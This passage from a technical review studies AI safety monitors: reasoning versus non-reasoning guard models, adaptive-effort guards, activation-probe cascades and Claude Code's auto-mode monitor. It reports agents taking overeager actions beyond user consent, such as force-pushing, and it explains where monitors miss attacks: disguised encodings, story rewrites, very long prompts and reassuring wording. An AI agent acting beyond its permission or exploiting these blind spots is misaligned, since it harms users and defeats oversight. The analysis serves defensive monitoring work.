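The model can also write its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. QwQ-32B's written numbers gave an average catch rate of 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without. The word probabilities from the same responses gave 16.8% with reasoning and 30.6% without. The written numbers take too few distinct values for an operator to set a threshold precisely, and on several test sets the catch rate at 1% was zero. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that reasons and then writes a risk score on a scale where, for example, 61 to 80 means high risk. Training a model to use such a scale may spread its scores better than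 prompting alone, but an operator should check its catch rate at a strict threshold before relying on it.

A cascade might avoid some of the problem, because the reasoning step wouldn't have to reach a 1% false-alarm rate alone. Without reasoning, the fine-tuned Llama classifier catches 62.6% of harmful inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate. Suppose the same model then rechecks the inputs it flagged, this time with reasoning and at its default threshold, where it catches 76.9% of harmful inputs and flags 15.3% of harmless ones. If the two modes made independent errors, the cascade would catch about 48% at a false-alarm rate just under 0.8%, which is better than 40% at 1%. Only about one harmless input in 20 would need reasoning.

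But the errors surely overlap. Overlap on harmless inputs would cause the cascade to raise more false alarms, and overlap on harmful inputs would cause it to catch more of them, so the true result could be better or worse. The experiment averaged the two scores but didn't test a cascade.

### Does reasoning change the verdict?

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, removed reasoning from a monitor's training as well as from its use. The training set had 127,465 examples, each with a verdict and a written chain of reasoning. Na trained two copies of a Llama model with 1.24 billion parameters, one to write the reasoning and then the verdict, and the other to write only the verdict. Both copies had the same data and training schedule, and Na repeated each training run three times.

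F1, the harmonic mean of the catch rate and the share of alarms that are real, was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without, a difference well within the variation between runs. GuardReasoner-1B, a published guard model that started from the same Llama model and the same examples but had further training on its reasoning, scored 82.05. The full reasoning training therefore gained at most 0.63 points over the model without reasoning.

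T5, an older type of text generator, scored 72.97 with reasoning and 80.02 without. Na treats this only as supporting evidence, because T5 may do badly when it has to continue a long text it has written.

Na also trained LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million parameters. An encoder reads the whole input at once and outputs a label without generating any text. LeanGuard scored 82.90, slightly higher than GuardReasoner-1B. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 44.8% of harmful cases, compared with 10.1% for the reasoning guard.

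Those two catch rates resemble the 40.0% and 13.8% that Chegini and colleagues found within one model, so reasoning probably explains much of the gap. But LeanGuard and the reasoning guard also differ in architecture, size and earlier training. Comparing the two Llama copies at a 1% false-alarm rate would isolate the effect of reasoning, but Na doesn't report that comparison.

Na offers an argument for why reasoning shouldn't help. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the correct verdict and $R$ the reasoning. The model writes $R$ from $X$ alone, so

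$$I(Y; R \mid X) = 0,$$

which means that the reasoning adds no information about the correct verdict. This is the data processing inequality again, and as with the encrypted message, computation can still make the information in the input usable. Na accepts this reply and rests the case on measurements of what the trained model does.

Na sampled the reasoning several times for each input and took a majority vote on the verdict, which changed the original verdict on only 5.08% of inputs. Na also trained a probe to read the verdict from the model's internal state at the end of the reasoning, then applied it to earlier points. The probe's average confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the end. Na concludes that the model reaches its verdict before it reasons and then writes a justification.

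The resampling result doesn't show that the monitor's verdict is independent of its reasoning, because resampling measures only how stable the verdict is. A model that solves an equation step by step will reach the same answer on most attempts, even though it might fail without the steps.

Even 5% can be substantial. If a model's first verdict is wrong on 20% of inputs, changing 5% of all verdicts could correct up to a quarter of its errors. The probe gives more direct evidence, but an average score can stay flat while the scores of individual inputs rise and fall.

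In other monitors, reasoning does change verdicts. The 8-billion-parameter Llama changed 768 of its verdicts on harmless inputs when it reasoned. *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard model to choose when to reason. Where the model chose to reason, reasoning corrected about 23% of its verdicts and turned about 17% from right to wrong. Random variation between runs accounts for some of these changes. Reasoning can change many verdicts and still have little net effect on accuracy, because the corrections and new errors can nearly cancel out. A difficulty signal that picked out the likely corrections would make it worthwhile for an operator to have the monitor reason more about some inputs than others.

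Na estimates that LeanGuard needs about a hundredth of the compute of the reasoning guard. The estimate assumes that the reasoning guard processes the whole input again for every token it generates. Software that runs language models usually stores the results of processing the input and computes only the new token. With 512 tokens of input and 100 tokens of reasoning, the guard would then do about 20% more arithmetic than without reasoning. Since it is also about three times as large as LeanGuard, it would need less than four times as much compute as LeanGuard. Reasoning still adds a serious delay, because the guard has to generate the 100 tokens one after another. The extra arithmetic also matters when the input is short or the reasoning is much longer.

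### Low, medium and high effort

Setting an effort level gives finer control than turning reasoning on or off. Kazemi Rad and colleagues ran OpenAI's guard model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at all three of its reasoning effort levels, as a comparison for their own guard model. They used five public safety tests and their own test of unfamiliar policies.

| Effort | Average F1 | Output tokens per input | Seconds per input |
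|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.5 | 199 | 8 |
| Medium | 90.0 | 570 | 22 |
| High | 82.0 | 1,600 | 63 |

Medium effort, which OpenAI says is the default, used almost three times as many tokens as low effort in these tests and did no better. High effort used eight times as many tokens as low and scored lower on all six tests, by between 4 and 11 points. In the same comparison, DynaGuard, an 8-billion-parameter guard model that can give its verdict with or without reasoning, had an average F1 of 83.9 with reasoning and 83.3 without.

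The model had a perfect score on HarmBench at low and medium effort but only 96 at high effort. Kazemi Rad and colleagues do not explain this surprising drop. Longer reasoning may have led the model to abandon correct verdicts, as sometimes happened with models answering questions about images.

Another possibility is that some responses had no usable verdict. Responses averaged 1,600 tokens, so some were presumably much longer, and a length limit would have cut those off before the verdict. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) notes that reasoning models often keep producing repetitive text after reaching the right answer, which would make such cutoffs more likely. If the scoring program counted missing or badly formatted verdicts as errors, scores would drop on very different tests at once, as they did. But the paper doesn't give a length limit for this model or explain how the program handled such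 responses, so this remains a guess.

High reasoning effort doesn't harm gpt-oss-safeguard-20b in general. The model averaged 72.2% at low effort, 75.6% at medium and 76.8% at high on a general-knowledge test in 14 languages, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). The report also gives the model's scores as a content classifier, but not by effort level.

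Counting the responses that contained no valid verdict would resolve much of the uncertainty. For now, the experiment is good evidence that medium effort is wasteful on ordinary moderation tests, but weak evidence that high effort makes verdicts worse.

### Easy tests, doubtful labels and short inputs

One objection to these comparisons is that the tests are too easy for reasoning to help much. In *BELLS-O* (2026), the small model Ministral-3b caught 97% of harmful exchanges about cyberattacks and 95% of those about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2, a far stronger model, caught nearly all of both. Na found that LeanGuard could match GuardReasoner-1B after reading at most 512 tokens of each input, partly because most of the public tests are short or put the decisive content early. Na suggests that reasoning should help more when policies have several steps, rules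 combine, or the monitor has to look something up.

This objection is reasonable for comparisons of F1 or accuracy, where scores bunch near the top, but it doesn't explain the results at a 1% false-alarm rate. In most of those tests, the monitors missed more than half of the harmful cases, so reasoning had plenty of room to improve the catch rate, but the rate fell.

One of OpenAI's internal tests of guard models is harder. A model has to apply several policies at once and gets credit only if every label is right. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models scored 46.3% and 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the general models they came from. All of these models reason, so the test shows that training for the task helps but not whether reasoning does. OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can beat gpt-oss-safeguard. That agrees with LeanGuard's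 results, though such a classifier needs new labels whenever the policy changes.

Doubtful labels could be a bigger problem for the results at a 1% false-alarm rate. Suppose 2% of the inputs labelled harmless in a test are really harmful. A perfect monitor would give them the same near-certain scores as the other harmful inputs. To bring the measured false-alarm rate down to 1%, the operator would have to raise the threshold until the monitor flagged only half of them. It would then also miss about half of the correctly labelled harmful inputs, so its measured catch rate would be about 50%. A worse monitor that gave the mislabelled inputs middling scores could look better.

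When a label is wrong, a reasoning monitor that is confidently right is scored as confidently wrong. Some of the labels probably are unreliable. On SafeRLHF, one of the nine safety sets, no model in the experiment by Chegini and colleagues matched the labels more than 71% of the time, with or without reasoning. Having people recheck the highest-scoring inputs among those labeled harmless would show how much of the lost catch rate comes from bad labels. Na tested the effect of wrong labels in training and found that LeanGuard's F1 fell only from 83.04 to 80.56 when 30% of the training labels were wrong. But neither LeanGuard nor the model it was compared with reasons, so the test doesn't show whether reasoning makes a monitor more or less sensitive to bad labels.

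The models are also small and mostly old by the standards of late 2026. Na's controlled comparison used models with about a billion parameters or fewer, and nearly all the models that Chegini and colleagues tested had 32 billion or fewer. On hallucination, the loss from reasoning at 1% was 11 points for the 8-billion-parameter Lynx and 3 points for the 70-billion-parameter Lynx. On safety, the Qwen models showed no such trend, with losses of 12, 2 and 12 points as size increased. A much stronger model might make fewer confident errors when it reasons, as QwQ-32B did on CovidQA.

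The biggest gap is between these tests and the work of monitoring agents. Most of the test inputs are single prompts, single replies or short question-and-answer sets, whereas a monitor reading a long session may have to connect a file the agent opened early on with a command it ran hours later. The FinanceBench results and the earlier results on finding a sequence in a long text suggest that reasoning could make a large difference there. But the FinanceBench results also suggest that the gain could be small at a strict threshold.

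A test on agent sessions would need reliable labels, and *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) names the lack of fully verifiable labels as a central difficulty in evaluating monitors for misbehaviour. The test would also need many harmless sessions. With only 100, a 1% false-alarm rate allows one false alarm, so a single mislabelled session could decide which monitor looks better.

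## Tests of monitors that choose their own effort

Researchers have built monitors that are meant to predict when more computation will correct a verdict. Some are guard models that decide when to write out their reasoning, and others are probes that send unclear cases on for more computation.

### How AdaGuard learns when to reason

AdaGuard, the guard model that Kazemi Rad and colleagues trained, takes a user's message and a list of written policies, and returns "violation" or "compliance" for each policy. The operator picks one of three modes. With reasoning off, the model gives only verdicts. With reasoning on, it analyses the message once and then reasons about every policy in turn. In the adaptive mode, it rates how hard each policy is to apply to the message, reasons about those it rates high, and gives only verdicts for the rest.

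The difficulty labels for the model's training examples came from three language models. Each judged every pair of message and policy 32 times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary. A pair counted as hard for a model if fewer than 85% of that model's verdicts agreed, meaning at least five of the 32 differed from the majority. A pair that was hard for any of the three got the label "hard".

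This measures how often each model disagrees with itself. If two models answered "violation" all 32 times and the third answered "compliance" all 32 times, the pair would count as easy, even though at least one model was wrong every time.

AdaGuard first learned to imitate examples of all three modes, but after this stage it reasoned on only 0.4% of policies in the adaptive mode. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, with one reward for deciding correctly when to reason and another for the verdict. When the model chose to reason, they set the verdict reward by running it again on the same pair without reasoning and checking whether reasoning had corrected the verdict, made it wrong or made no difference.

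Take a message that asks for password-stealing software, disguised in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. The training data includes messages disguised in this way. One of the policies forbids malware except in authorised security testing. The correct verdict is "violation", and the pair has the label "hard". AdaGuard could earn these rewards:

| What AdaGuard does | Reward for timing | Reward for verdict |
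|---|---|---|
| Reasons and is right, but is wrong without reasoning | +1 | +1.5 |
| Reasons and is right, and is also right without reasoning | +1 | +1 |
| Reasons and is wrong, and is also wrong without reasoning | +1 | −0.75 |
| Reasons and is wrong, but is right without reasoning | +1 | −1.25 |
| Rates the pair easy, skips reasoning and is right | −1.5 | +1 |
| Rates the pair easy, skips reasoning and is wrong | −1.5 | −0.5 |

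The penalty is 1.5 for skipping reasoning on a hard case and 1 for rating a pair easy and reasoning anyway. If a pair is labeled "easy", skipping reasoning earns +1 for timing, while unnecessary reasoning lowers the reward for the verdict from 1 to 0.8.

Another language model grades the written reasoning, and the grade scales the verdict reward. The highest grade raises the reward for a corrected verdict from 1.5 to 2.25. A good grade can't raise the reward for unnecessary reasoning or reduce the penalty for a wrong verdict, because that would teach the model to write well instead of judging well. Training also rescales each reward across 16 attempts at the same prompt before combining them, so the combined reward isn't the sum of the two columns.

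The verdict rewards are close to the ideal escalation rule of Jitkrittum and colleagues, which calls for a second look if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than the penalty for taking it. For a pair labelled easy, reasoning that corrects a wrong verdict scores 2 points more than skipping the reasoning and being wrong. Reasoning that makes a correct verdict wrong scores 2.25 points less than skipping it and being right, and reasoning that changes nothing loses 0.2 or 0.25 points. Before any grading, reasoning therefore raises the expected reward if it makes a correct verdict more likely by over about ten percentage points.

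The timing reward fits that rule less well, because it depends on the difficulty labels. The three models would probably disagree about a request like "clean up old branches", so it would be labeled "hard". AdaGuard would then lose points for not reasoning about it, even though reasoning can't supply the missing information.

The opposite mistake, labeling a hard pair "easy", is more dangerous. It happens when all three models confidently misjudge a disguised request. If AdaGuard also skips reasoning and gets the verdict wrong, it receives +1 for timing and loses only 0.5 for the verdict, the smallest penalty for any wrong verdict. Training can correct this only if AdaGuard reasons about the pair in one of its attempts, because a corrected verdict then receives the full 1.5 whatever the label.

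### What adaptive reasoning gained

Kazemi Rad and colleagues tested AdaGuard on five public safety tests and on their own test of unfamiliar policies. The main version started from Gemma4-E4B, a small model that they count as having 4 billion parameters.

| Mode | Average F1 | Output tokens per input | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 89.3 | 116 | 2.6 |
| Full reasoning | 89.7 | 1,069 | 11.6 |
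| Adaptive reasoning | 90.3 | 669 | 7.5 |

The adaptive mode used 37% fewer tokens than full reasoning, but almost six times as many as no reasoning. Its average gain of one point over no reasoning is hard to trust, because the results table gives one score per mode and test, without error bars, and the differences range from a loss of 1.0 point on WildGuard to a gain of 2.9 on SORRY-Bench. WildGuard's test set has about 1,700 prompts, so a score near 84% has a standard error of roughly 0.9 points from sampling alone. On SORRY-Bench, full reasoning scored 3.3 points below no reasoning. The adaptive mode may have beaten both because it chose better when to reason, or by chance.

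The test of unfamiliar policies gives better evidence, because it has 12,291 inputs and a standard error of about 0.3 points. AdaGuard scored 86.6 without reasoning and 88.2 in each of the other two modes. In the adaptive mode, it used reasoning for 32% of the policies. Using reasoning for a random third of them would have produced roughly a third of the gain, or about half a point, so AdaGuard seems to choose policies where reasoning helps.

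Part of this success may be specific to the test, because the same automated process produced the training data and the test's policies, verdicts and difficulty labels. One language model wrote the reference verdicts and another checked them. A person rechecked 82 examples and, in about 7% of them, disagreed with the checking model about whether the reference verdict was correct. If reference verdicts are wrong at a similar rate, the errors could easily outweigh a difference of 1.6 points.

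Before reinforcement learning, reasoning raised F1 by 7 to 9 points on pairs labeled hard and changed little on those labeled easy. In a second version of AdaGuard, built on a weaker model, full reasoning raised F1 on hard pairs from 21.8 to 44.9, and the adaptive mode reached 44.8. A model's disagreement with itself is therefore a useful sign that reasoning will help. But hard pairs can remain difficult even when the model can reason. In the adaptive mode, the Gemma version scored 63.5 on hard pairs and 90.0 on easy ones.

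When the researchers removed the no-reasoning comparison run from the reward, AdaGuard was using reasoning on nearly every policy within 60 training steps. The timing reward can't prevent this, because a model that rates every policy as hard and always reasons gets +1 every time. With the full reward, AdaGuard used reasoning on 37% of policies after one pass through the training data and scored about the same as the versions that always reasoned.

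An operator should also compare adaptive reasoning with using a larger model. Gemma-4-26B, a general model without guard training, averaged 90.3 on the same tests when the researchers prompted it to give only verdicts. It used 121 tokens and 3.9 seconds per input, about half the adaptive mode's time. OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter guard model at low effort also matched the adaptive mode, using less than a third of the tokens. The case for AdaGuard is that it is smaller and needs much less memory than either model.

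The paper measures F1 at the model's own verdicts, so the catch rate at a 1% false-alarm rate is unknown. Reasoning lowered that catch rate in the comparisons by Chegini and colleagues, so the three modes could rank differently on that measure. A strict threshold would also be awkward to set in the adaptive mode. Reasoning pushes scores towards 0 and 1, so an operator would probably need separate thresholds for verdicts with and without reasoning.

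### Probes with optional extra terms

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, added terms that multiply activations together, so that a combination of activations can count as evidence of harm even if none of them does alone. They call this a truncated polynomial classifier, because the monitor can stop after any number of terms. The score after $n$ terms is

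$$P_n(z) = w_0 + z^\top w_1 + \sum_{k=2}^{n}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_r^{[k]}\left(z^\top u_r^{[k]}\right)^k.$$

Here $z$ is the average of one layer's activations over the whole prompt. The researchers fixed $R$ at 64, and training sets the other quantities. The part before the sums is an ordinary linear probe. Each further term raises 64 weighted sums of the activations to the power $k$, which produces products of $k$ activations without a separate weight for each product. For a layer with 5,376 activations, the second term needs about 344,000 parameters, whereas a full table of pairwise weights would have 29 million entries.

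The monitor computes the linear part first and converts the score to a probability. It stops if the probability is below a chosen limit $\tau$ or above $1-\tau$, and otherwise adds the next term. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1 and the linear part gives a score of 0.4, which corresponds to a probability of 60%. The monitor continues because this is between 10% and 90%. If the second term adds 2.1 to the score, the probability rises to 92% and the monitor stops with a verdict of "harmful". To make the early verdicts usable, the researchers trained one term at a time and froze the earlier ones. Versions whose terms were all trained together gave unreliable verdicts when they stopped early.

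They tested probes on four language models, using prompts from the WildGuardMix safety dataset and averaging over five training runs:

| Monitored model | F1, linear probe | F1, all five terms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.0 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.2 | 84.5 |

The gains were small on average but larger for some kinds of harm. On Gemma, accuracy rose by almost ten points for requests about individuals' private information and about social stereotypes. When the monitor added terms only for ambiguous prompts, it often scored about as well as when it computed all five.

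Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that their probes and the small neural networks used for comparison often don't improve steadily with more compute. On an early layer of the Llama model, using all five terms gave a score of 84.42, compared with 84.47 for the linear probe alone.

Stopping early also saves very little computation in absolute terms. The full classifier has 1.4 million parameters, 257 times as many as the linear probe, but running it once takes only about a twenty-thousandth of the arithmetic that a 27-billion-parameter model does for a single token. An operator might as well compute all five terms for every prompt and use the difficulty signal only to decide when to call a language model.

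The extra terms matter much less than a change in the data. The Gemma classifier scored 98.3 on examples held back from the training set, but 88.9 on the official test set. On ToxicChat, a separate set of chatbot messages, the extra terms did lower the false-alarm rate from 12.5% to 8.0% and raise the catch rate from 78.7% to 82.2%. Some of the remaining false alarms reflect different definitions of harm, but at 8% a monitor would still flag 80,000 of every million harmless messages.

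### Passing cases from a probe to a language model

A language model uses far more compute than a probe, so calling it selectively saves a lot of compute. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built a cascade to find conversations in which a chatbot's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. Their probe, which read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, used about a millionth as much compute as medium-sized language models that performed comparably.

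The cascade ranks all conversations by probe score and sends the ones nearest the median to a language model. With a budget of 10%, it sends those between the 45th and 55th percentiles. Their final score is the average of the probe's score and the language model's, while all other conversations keep the probe's score.

For most of the language models, the cascade performed as well as the model on its own while using a third to a half of the compute. It did at least as well as a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama while using that model on only 40% of the conversations. Even a 1-billion-parameter model that was worse than the probe improved the results, which suggests that the two make different mistakes. The cascade didn't beat the strongest language model, but it came close with much less compute.

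McKenzie and colleagues also tried escalating the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring conversations, and found that escalating those near the median worked most consistently. This is one of the few direct comparisons between suspicion and uncertainty as signals of difficulty, but the test sets gave uncertainty an advantage. Half the conversations in them were high-stakes, so the median score lay near the boundary between the two classes. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the median action is plainly harmless, and the cascade would escalate actions like that instead of the suspicious ones. A monitor for rare harm should escalate actions that score near its alarm threshold.

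The tests also contained few ambiguous conversations. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each one from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded those with middling ratings. This made the labels more reliable but removed many of the cases that an operator would want to check again.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe alone caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. The researchers therefore recommend using the probe as a first filter, with a false-alarm rate of perhaps 20% to 40%. A rate that high would catch far more high-stakes conversations, but it would send at least a fifth of ordinary traffic to the language model.

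In their study of cyberattack requests to Gemini, Kramár and colleagues placed the escalation band around the alarm threshold. They first tried a band of equal width on either side, then chose the upper and lower limits separately. The second method is more flexible, which is useful because passing an attack and blocking a harmless prompt do different amounts of harm. Relative to a missed attack, their weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily and a false alarm on a legitimate security question less than half as heavily.

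The probe and the language model in the cascade, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had quite different weaknesses:

| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on legitimate security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
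| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **Weighted error** | **2.64%** | **2.04%** |

(A jailbreak is a change to a prompt meant to get around a model's safeguards.)

These differences help explain how the cascade could have a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. They also explain why escalating more cases eventually increased the error, because Flash's verdicts replaced the probe's in cases where the probe was more reliable. The gain in accuracy is much less certain than the saving, since the error bars are wide and the researchers chose the best setting from the test results, which makes it look slightly better than it is.

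Flash also did better as the cascade's second check than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger and more expensive model, at every level of spending. This was despite a cost estimate that made Pro look less expensive than it was, because it left out the tokens Pro uses for thinking.

### What the difficulty signals miss

All of these monitors need a difficulty signal that takes far less compute than the effort it controls. Distance from a threshold takes almost no extra compute once the monitor has its first score. An operator could hardly measure disagreement on live traffic, since AdaGuard's labels took 96 verdicts per pair. AdaGuard's rating is a quick prediction of those labels, adjusted by the reward for fixing verdicts.

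| Signal | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between repeated verdicts | Inputs on which a model wavers | Inputs that a model misreads the same way every time |
| Distance from the alarm threshold | Inputs with middling scores | Harmful inputs that get a very low score |
| Distance from the median score | Inputs near the boundary, if half are harmful | Nearly all harmful inputs, if harm is rare |
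| Self-predicted difficulty | Inputs that resemble hard training examples | New kinds of hard input |

A cascade that escalates only when its judges disagree would not recheck errors they all share, such as the 51 items that all nine language-model judges got wrong in the study described earlier.

Single words can mislead probes. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe rated a message about a food delivery as high-stakes because it mentioned an "emergency exit", and changed its rating when they removed the word "emergency". Reassuring language lowered the probe's score, as in a prompt that advocated "responsible money laundering". So did placing a request for ways to harass people after a request for a Barcelona itinerary. If such a message scores low enough, the monitor treats it as an easy case and never passes it to the language model.

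Long prompts cause a similar failure. In the Gemini study, a linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long prompts, because a short harmful request hardly affects an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The probe chosen for the cascade instead uses the highest score from any short stretch of text. The polynomial classifiers also average activations over the whole prompt, so they probably share the linear probe's weakness. Their extra terms are calculated from that average, so they can't recover information lost in the averaging.

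How much harm a cascade misses depends on whether the first monitor's errors score inside the escalation band. The Gemini probe missed 42.5% of the attacks rewritten as stories, and Flash missed 20.7%. If all of these attacks scored inside the band, the cascade would miss 20.7% of them. If the probe's misses all scored below the band, the cascade would miss at least 42.5%, however good the second model was. An operator can check this by counting how many of the first monitor's misses on known attacks scored inside the band.

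The advantage of self-predicted difficulty over the other signals is that a model can rate an input as hard even when it is confident in its verdict. A guard model could learn to reason about any program that assembles a string from fragments, even if the program looks harmless. It would then examine the disguised login token, which a quick check might pass with a confident low score. To learn this, the model needs training examples in which reasoning exposed something the quick verdict missed, and an attacker may use a disguise that the examples don't cover.

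Another option is to run two different low-compute monitors on every input and escalate when they disagree. This might catch a probe's confident mistake about "responsible money laundering", because a small language model reading the text could classify it differently. The results with the 1-billion-parameter model suggest that even a weak second monitor could be useful. But running the second monitor on every input would take far more compute than using a probe alone, and the pair would still miss harmful inputs that mislead both monitors.

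## Results from deployed monitors

AI companies already monitor live traffic with systems that spend more effort on some inputs than on others, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published some of the results. Their figures come from real users and working agents, which most of the laboratory tests lacked. But each company chose what to measure on its own monitor, and some of the most useful comparisons are missing.

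### Claude Code auto mode

In Claude Code's auto mode, a monitor model decides whether an action may go ahead, so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. Most actions never reach the monitor, because fixed rules let the agent read files, search text and edit files inside the project folder, where the user can undo a change. The monitor checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

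These rules are also a difficulty signal, based on how much damage a type of action could do rather than how suspicious a particular action looks. They use almost no compute, and an agent can't change their result by arguing. But they depend on a well-chosen list. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written their own rules allowing certain shell commands, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Many of those rules allowed any command that starts with "python", which lets an agent run practically anything. Auto mode ignores rules that broad, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip the monitor.

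The monitor's quick filter answers with a single token, and its instructions tell it to err towards blocking. The second check, on the actions that the filter flags, uses the same model and the same input, with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Anthropic measured the filter alone and then both stages together:

| Test | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
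| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one in which the agent tries to help but does more than the user would allow.

The cascade blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so these figures also give the second stage's own error rates. On harmless actions, it upheld 0.4/8.5 of the filter's alarms, or about 5%, and cleared the other 95%. The filter caught 93.4% of the real overeager actions and the full cascade caught 83%, so the share of real dangers that the second stage saw and released was

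$$1 - \frac{0.83}{0.934} \approx 11\%.$$

On the synthetic attempts, it released about 4%.

Suppose the monitor checks 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. The second stage prevents about 810 false alarms but lets through about one more dangerous action. Leaving compute aside, the second stage is worth using if a miss is less than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. It isn't obvious whether that holds when a false alarm leads to one retry and a missed action could wipe a production database.

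However, false alarms add up in long sessions. Auto mode hands control back to the user after 20 denials. An agent doing nothing wrong would reach that limit after about 235 checked actions on average with the filter alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages. Users who kept getting control back would soon be clicking "approve" again, which auto mode was meant to prevent.

The second look needs less compute than a separate monitor would. Only the last instruction changes, so the model can reuse nearly all the computation from its first reading of the session. The added compute is mainly for the written reasoning, which the model produces for about 8.5% of checked actions.

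### What the auto mode figures leave open

The test on real overeager actions has only 52 cases, so its results are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 29% for the cascade's miss rate, and from about 5% to 23% for the share of dangers that the second stage released. The difference between 11% on real actions and 4% on synthetic ones could therefore be partly chance.

Anthropic's account of the misses suggests that some of the difference is real. In most of those it examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the monitor took this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the stored history of the code. A synthetic data theft is less likely to include anything that looks like consent, so the monitor has less to misread. Anthropic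 tried rewording the instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

All the extra misses are actions that the filter had flagged, so in those cases the one-token answer was right and the reasoned answer was wrong. But the filter's instructions favour blocking, so this doesn't show that it is better at judging actions. Anthropic would have to run both at the same false-alarm rate to compare them fairly.

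Anthropic hasn't published a comparison between the full monitor and the filter alone at the same false-alarm rate. The filter's yes or no comes with a probability, so Anthropic could raise the threshold until the filter alone had a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. If the filter still caught more than 83% of overeager actions, the second stage, which reasons in writing, would be making the monitor worse. This is a real possibility, since the guard models that Chegini and colleagues tested caught less harm with reasoning than without it when false alarms had to be rare.

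Anthropic also hasn't reported how the monitor performs when it reasons about every action, but the published figures give bounds. It would catch the same 83%, plus any of the 6.6% that the filter missed, so its catch rate would be between 83% and 89.6%. The filter therefore lowers the cascade's catch rate by at most 6.6 percentage points, and possibly not at all. Reasoning about every action would also produce a false-alarm rate of at least 0.4% and require almost 12 times as many reasoned checks.

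### Later tests of auto mode

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team users and published several new tests. These tests measure the monitor's two stages together, so they don't show how much the second stage adds.

In the largest test, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in Claude Code. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's block rate didn't change with the length of the session.

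Auto mode missed 116 of the commands, and the testers had refused only six of those. Adding a person who reviews every request the way these testers did would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who reviewed only a few selected requests might do better, since attention fell as the number of requests grew.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also doesn't report auto mode's false-alarm rate in this test, which matters because a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

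Another test used attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the monitor after seeing some of the successful attacks, and Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate over both sets fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic says it did this mainly by giving the monitor more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. This fits the theory that a second look helps more when it brings new information. But Anthropic doesn't report how the changes affected false alarms, and it added new rules at about the same time.

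Anthropic also compared real sessions with manual approval and auto mode that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so they may have used the two modes for different kinds of work. Neither figure includes harms that the safety systems failed to flag.

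Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, tested three Claude models in auto mode against planted instructions, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. With permission checks turned off, the average success rate was still only 0.09%, so the models themselves were resisting nearly all the attacks and the monitor had almost nothing left to catch.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

A cascade can also put more effort into its second stage by using a larger model that doesn't write out any reasoning. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors of this kind that Anthropic built to guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These monitors score an exchange while the monitored model is still writing its reply.

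The researchers began with a single classifier that read every exchange. They then built a cascade in which a smaller model screened everything and passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one. Each run of the smaller model cost about a third as much as a run of the larger one. The first stage's share of the total cost was therefore

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 0.10 \times 1} \approx 77\%,$$

which matches the reported figure. Even with no escalation at all, the operator would have saved only another 23%. This cascade cost 5.4 times less than the single classifier, but a newer version of the larger model accounted for a threefold saving by itself. The cascade design contributed roughly a factor of two.

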